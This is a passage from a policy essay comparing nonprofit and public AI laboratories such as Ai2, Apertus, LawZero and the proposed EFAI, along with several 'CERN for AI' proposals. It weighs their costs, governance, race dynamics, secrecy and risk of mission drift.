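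The laboratory kept to its official purpose of making a weapon, even though the reason that had persuaded many people to join no longer applied. Staff had no shares to protect, but momentum, loyalty, curiosity and a wish to end the war with Japan kept them working.

The pressure increased in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. That October the scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. Some of them thought it could become a weapon of genocide. Three months later President Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead, and Los Alamos tested the first full hydrogen device in 1952.

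Unlike the scientists, Truman had been elected, so he had a better claim to speak for the American public. But people in other countries, who had no vote, also had to live with the hydrogen bomb. Hart and colleagues' model leaves such people out too. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, after hearings that examined his opposition to the bomb, and this ended his work as a government adviser.

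## AI research without commercial owners, and the proposals for a CERN for AI

AI research also has nonprofit and public laboratories, although none trains models at the frontier. Researchers and politicians have proposed much larger ones, often under the name "CERN for AI". In *A CERN for AI and the global governance*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dates his own proposal to 2017. The plans that now share the name have little else in common. Wright pointed out in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping* (2023) that it is often unclear whether a plan aims to make AI safer or more capable.

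### The laboratories that exist

The best-known AI research organization without a commercial owner is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up as a nonprofit in 2014. It publishes its OLMo language models with their training data and code, so anyone can study or rebuild them. In early 2025 its Tülu 3 405B model rivalled OpenAI's and DeepSeek's on several tests, according to an Associated Press interview carried by Newsday. But Ai2 built it on a model Meta had already trained, so Meta had paid for most of the computing.

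Ai2's own models were further behind. Nathan Lambert, who worked on them, recalls in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* (2026) that the institute was too slow to react to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released its first in September 2024. Ai2 hoped to release OLMo 3 by mid-2025 but released it in November.

Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026. Microsoft hired him along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two research leaders, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. GeekWire later counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. The chair of Ai2's board, Bill Hilf, said Farhadi wanted to work at the extreme frontier, and the board had to ask whether trying to keep up was the best use of a charity's money.

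Ai2's funding was changing too. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its general yearly grant with grants for specific proposals, and that it would favour practical uses of AI over open models. The fund replied that Ai2's mission had not changed and that the fund's own strategy was still being developed. GeekWire reported that Ai2 had already secured the money for its 2026 programmes. Ai2 also still has a five-year, $152 million project, supported by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, to build open models for science.

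Apertus is a public model from Switzerland. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, along with details of its data and training. Its developers compared it with Meta's Llama 3, which companies had been able to download since 2024. Apertus therefore started about a year behind Llama 3, and further behind the most advanced models.

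The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, roughly what OpenAI burns in six hours at its 2026 rate. He wants to build an AI that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own, rather than catch up with companies like OpenAI. Such an AI could check others, for example by estimating the chance that an action they propose would cause harm.

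The European Commission's RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) helps scientists use AI and has no flagship model. The Commission started it as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from the EU's research budget. In October 2026 it asked companies and charities to contribute computing power, software, models or money. Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation were among the first to pledge support, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*. Donors must show support for science beyond their direct commercial interests. A laboratory that builds its methods around a donor's chips or models may still find it expensive to switch later.

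### Does staying out of the race protect them?

These bodies may have kept to their purposes because they stay out of the AI race, so nobody offers them large sums to change. Their records fit this explanation but also many others, and Apertus and LawZero are less than two years old. There is also a selection effect, because a nonprofit that joins the race soon needs investors, as OpenAI did, and is then no longer a pure nonprofit. The remaining pure nonprofits are therefore outside the race almost by definition.

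Ai2 provides better evidence because it did compete a little. It kept publishing its models openly, and its directors had no shares that would have gained value if it had stopped. However, a nonprofit can still lose much of its ability to do this work, as Ai2 did when many of the people who could build the models left for a company with far more computing power.

Ai2 may or may not be drifting from its mission, which Farhadi had described as using AI breakthroughs to solve some of humanity's biggest problems. He had strongly promoted openness as a way to do this. Grants for practical projects could serve the mission well, but fewer open models would make it harder for outsiders to study how AI works. If Ai2 does drift, resource dependence will explain it better than greed, since nobody at the foundation gets richer when the institute changes direction.

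The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) recommends an irrevocable endowment for a proposed AI governance institute, so that its funder couldn't influence the research. Such an endowment would be affordable for a small institute but not for a frontier laboratory. At a payout of 5 percent a year, a laboratory that spends €10 billion a year would need one of €200 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth nearly that much in March 2026, but it consists of shares in a frontier laboratory.

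### What European governments have started

In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large AI data centres. She called this public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI", EUbusiness reported. Switzerland, which hosts much of CERN, might be excluded. A Commission spokeswoman said the reference to CERN was symbolic, according to SRF's *Schweiz riskiert Ausschluss aus dem «Cern für KI»* (2025).

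A gigafactory differs from CERN in a more basic way, because it provides computing power to companies, universities and public bodies with their own aims. It has no research mission to drift from. In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, a critic argues that Europe needs a real research centre instead.

Governments are also using public money to create private laboratories. SPRIND, Germany's innovation agency, is running a €125 million competition to find and build three companies that could reach the frontier, according to its *Next Frontier AI*. The EU's planned Frontier AI Initiative would hand over the ventures it supports once "private capital can take over". The Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* describes this handover as justified. It may be good industrial policy, but any protection that public ownership provided would end just as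 a laboratory became successful.

The European Commission is also paying for at least one open model. In June 2026 it chose a group called EUROPA to build one that covers all 24 official EU languages, according to its *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as winner of Frontier AI Grand Challenge*.

The closest thing to a public laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched on 2 December 2026. Under the plan reported in Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, member states would own a consortium that would own a nonprofit laboratory. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years, part of it in computing time and engineering help. The laboratory would work on scientific research and models of the physical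 world.

The seven governments are also considering giving EFAI 100 million hours of processor time a year. That equals about 11,400 AI chips running day and night, whereas OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000 chips at the start of 2025. EFAI's founders want both open science and new companies, but they haven't yet set the licence terms for who can use the results. A strict publication rule would be easiest to adopt now, before any result is worth much money.

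### An open research centre for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has the most detailed plan for a CERN for AI. In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) propose a laboratory that would advance the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and, from the first day, strengthen Europe's economy and security. These aims could conflict, for example if a European company wanted to sell a model that the laboratory's researchers thought unreliable. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes separate bodies for such aims, one that would spread access to advanced AI and another that would do safety research.

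Petropoulos and colleagues would guard against mission drift by reserving at least 25 percent of the laboratory's computing and staff spending for basic research, because money tends to move towards projects with quick results. Outsiders could check whether the laboratory followed this rule, but managers could still choose the most profitable kinds of basic research. For example, the category includes research on how to stop models from making things up, which companies that sell chatbots also want.

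The founding members would be EU countries, their partners in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Each would send a political representative to a board that appoints the director. Each country's votes would depend partly on how much it had paid, and major decisions would need a large majority. The board would also have to approve any significant step to scale up or release a model.

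If approval required two thirds of the votes, countries with just over a third could block a release, but the country most worried about it could not do so alone. Two panels of independent experts would audit the laboratory and advise the board but would have no veto.

The laboratory would publish its models at first. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license them to vetted companies, and it would run the most dangerous ones itself and sell access. Petropoulos and colleagues expect that sales could bring in more than the research costs, and they suggest sharing the surplus among the members. Governments would then have a financial reason to keep even the most dangerous models on sale.

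The proposed legal form, a Joint Undertaking, would allow this. It is a type of EU partnership whose board can decide to pay a surplus out to its members, so it has no nondistribution constraint. The EU's governments can also change a Joint Undertaking's rules by a qualified majority, whereas every member state must accept a change to CERN's convention.

### A closed island and a world monopoly

In April 2023, a few months before he took charge of the British government's AI taskforce, the investor Ian Hogarth described an "island" for AI research in the *Financial Times*. Researchers would build the most powerful AI only at this highly secure site, which would have no connection to outside networks. Governments would ban anyone else from trying, and companies could sell a system only after the island's researchers had proved it safe. Hogarth compared the island to CERN because an intergovernmental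 body would run it without a profit motive, but CERN publishes its results and has no power to ban rivals. He offered the idea as a thought experiment and did not set out rules for membership or voting.

The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would put a similar idea into a treaty. Its members would build advanced AI together and ban all other AI work above a set amount of computing power. According to *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, they would share the benefits among the signatories and release results only after showing they were safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a single team has no reason to cut safety because it has nobody to race against.

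The limit on computing power would have to keep falling. If researchers halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, it will need only about 3 percent as much after five years. By then, MAGIC's inspectors would have to watch many more data centres.

The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) proposes training all frontier models at one facility, supervised by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under this plan, only countries that accepted verifiable limits could import large numbers of AI chips. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, prefers combining today's separate efforts into one secure international project, though he says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that he isn't totally sure this is the right plan.

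### A consortium of states and firms

In 2025 Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research nonprofit, suggested learning from Intelsat, a consortium that the United States and other countries created in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite system. MacAskill and Hadshar expected AGI, like communications satellites, to have mainly commercial uses, whereas CERN sells almost nothing. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment and could choose a company to hold their stake. The American company, Comsat, began with about 61 percent of the votes but needed some support from other members on major questions.

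An AI organization modeled on Intelsat could give companies a reason to join by sharing its profits with them. But the owners would keep the residual claim, so they would have the same motive as a company's stockholders to put profit first. Countries too poor to invest much would have few votes.

Intelsat's later history is also discouraging for anyone who relies on a treaty, because its treaty didn't stop the members from privatizing it once they wanted to. In 1984 President Reagan decided that private competitors were in the American national interest, and a rival launched its first satellite four years later. The members turned Intelsat into a private company in 2001 and kept a small public body to supervise its remaining duties. By then Intelsat had connected most of the world, so its members could reasonably say it had done its job.

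| Proposal | Main purpose | Openness | Members | Who could stop a project | Private rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European research centre | Trustworthy AI and European growth | Open at first, then less so | European states and Canada | The board of member states | Free to continue |
| Hogarth's island | Powerful AI without a race | Closed until proved safe | Governments, not specified | Not specified | Banned from the same work |
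| MAGIC | Powerful AI without a race | Closed until shown to be safe | States that sign | The member states together | Banned above a computing limit |
| Intelsat for AI | Commercial AI with shared returns | Shared services, guarded technology | States and chosen companies | Members with enough votes | Could join or compete |

### What a public laboratory would cost

The Centre for Future Generations estimates that its proposed laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, or €10–11.7 billion a year. About €8.3 billion of the yearly cost would go to data centres.

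| Spending | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| CERN members' contributions, 2026 | CHF 1.23 billion |
| The Centre's European laboratory | €10–11.7 billion |
| OpenAI's expected cash burn, 2026 | $45 billion |
| Microsoft's planned infrastructure spending, 2025 | $80 billion |

The proposed laboratory would cost roughly eight or nine times as much as CERN, and its data centres would cost about an eighth of what Microsoft planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Microsoft had also started far ahead. Europe's eight shared public supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips, most of them old, according to *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024). Microsoft was aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024.

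The estimate also dates from 2024. The Centre for Future Generations itself says that the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year, or about 12-fold over two years. The whole budget needn't grow that fast, but a sum that might have been enough to develop a frontier model in 2024 probably wouldn't be enough now. AI chips last about four years, so the members would also have to pay to replace most of the equipment soon after the first three years.

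Petropoulos and colleagues reply that China's DeepSeek did well with comparatively little money, and that new methods have made size less important. This is a good argument for a laboratory that studies reliability in models slightly behind the best. It is weaker if the most dangerous behaviour appears first in the largest models, because public researchers would see it only after a company had built those models.

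### Would it just add a competitor?

If a public laboratory caught up, it could make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case, with enmity at 0.5, adding a sixth equally capable team lowers every team's safety from 0.4 to 0.33 and raises the risk of disaster from 60 to 67 percent. A laboratory far behind the others would put less pressure on them but also have less influence over their behavior.

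*A CERN for AI is a distraction* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the politically realistic version of the proposal is a catch-up laboratory that would do little for safety. A reply to the post, drafted with the help of Claude, predicts that such a laboratory would stay two or three generations behind. The post mainly argues that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. It recommends a treaty banning the most dangerous uses and developments, followed by an inspectorate like the IAEA.

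Juijn and colleagues disagree about what is missing, because they consider the safety of frontier AI an unsolved scientific problem that Europe can't rely on regulation alone to solve. If they are right, a public laboratory could help even without leading AI development, as long as companies used its results. It could also train the people inspectors would need to test advanced models. But the laboratory could only publish its safety methods, and requiring companies to use them would take a law.

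A public laboratory has no stockholders, but ministers who fund it to make Europe more competitive could still press it to hurry. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that competition, profit and speed work against safety throughout an economy devoted to growth.

### Secrecy and military use

CERN can publish almost everything because its results rarely help anyone cause harm. A powerful AI model might help someone attack computers or develop a biological weapon, and nobody can recall the model once others have copied it. Under the European proposal, the laboratory would therefore become less open as its models became more capable. That is sensible, but it makes openness a weak test of mission drift, because if the laboratory stopped publishing, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was protecting the public or its income.

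The expert panels could help if the laboratory let them publish their reasons, even when the model had to stay secret. Petropoulos and colleagues want parts of one panel's audits to be public and free from management's influence. They would also treat hiding information without a security reason as grounds for ending a research programme.

States might want the model for their armed forces. Juijn and colleagues mention cyberwarfare among the threats a CERN for AI could help Europe resist, and tools that find weaknesses in computers can serve attackers as well as defenders. Petropoulos and colleagues would restrict sensitive work to secure teams and trusted members, which helps protect it from spies but doesn't stop the members' own defence ministries from using it.

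Some proponents of a CERN for AI want politicians on the board because they think open political control is better than hidden influence. Voters in the member countries could then hold someone responsible. People elsewhere would not have that protection, and a ban on military work like CERN's would help them more. But governments would find such a ban much harder to accept for AI than for particle physics.

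### Delay and recruitment

International bodies can take years to set up and, as with ITER, decades to deliver. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore reject a treaty organisation. They point out that EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it.

Building an AI facility takes longer than founding it. The Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025 but didn't invite applications until July 2026, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. It expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and building will start later that year. Founding an institution quickly also makes its mission less secure, because governments can usually change a legal form as quickly as they can create it.

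A public laboratory would have to recruit from the same small group of people as companies do. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reports that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States go into industry, up from around 20 percent two decades ago. EuroHPC had only 36 staff at the end of 2023, despite a plan to hire many more.

Petropoulos and colleagues answer that EuroHPC chose restrictive hiring rules that the law didn't require, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute recruited well although it was part of the government. Salaries needn't be an obstacle either. Paying 500 researchers €1 million a year each would cost €500 million, about 5 percent of the laboratory's budget. Politicians may find such salaries harder to defend than data centres that cost far more.

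A public laboratory also can't match companies' offers of shares that might multiply in value. This is partly an advantage for the laboratory by Glaeser and Shleifer's reasoning, because staff without shares gain less from cutting corners. People who give up the chance of such wealth to join are also likely to care about the laboratory's purpose. But the departures from Ai2 suggest that some researchers want computing power as much as pay, so a public laboratory with too few chips would lose them even if it paid well.

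### Which plans need limits on private laboratories

The island, MAGIC and the Future of Life Institute's single facility all need governments to stop private laboratories from doing the same work. Without a ban, a closed laboratory that refused to release anything until it was safe would fall behind companies that didn't wait.

Brundage's plan needs the companies' agreement, but each company would do best if the others joined and it did not. Suppose five equally strong laboratories each have a 20 percent chance of winning the race. If four merge and slow down, the fifth's chance might rise to 60 percent, so each laboratory has a reason to stay out. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* would support a pause combined with a merger but considers it unrealistic, partly because of the egos of company leaders.

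The European research centre could go ahead without limits on anyone else. It could produce useful research and help European companies, but it would have little effect on the risks that American and Chinese laboratories take. An Intelsat for AI could also start without a ban if companies expected to earn more as members. Otherwise, the strongest companies would stay out, and the consortium would become another competitor.

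If governments could enforce a ban, they might not need a joint laboratory to prevent a race. The laboratory could still help the ban last, because countries that left would lose their share of its medicines and discoveries. But giving the laboratory a monopoly would make mission drift more dangerous, because no rival could show that a safer way of working was possible, and staff who objected would have nowhere else to do the work.
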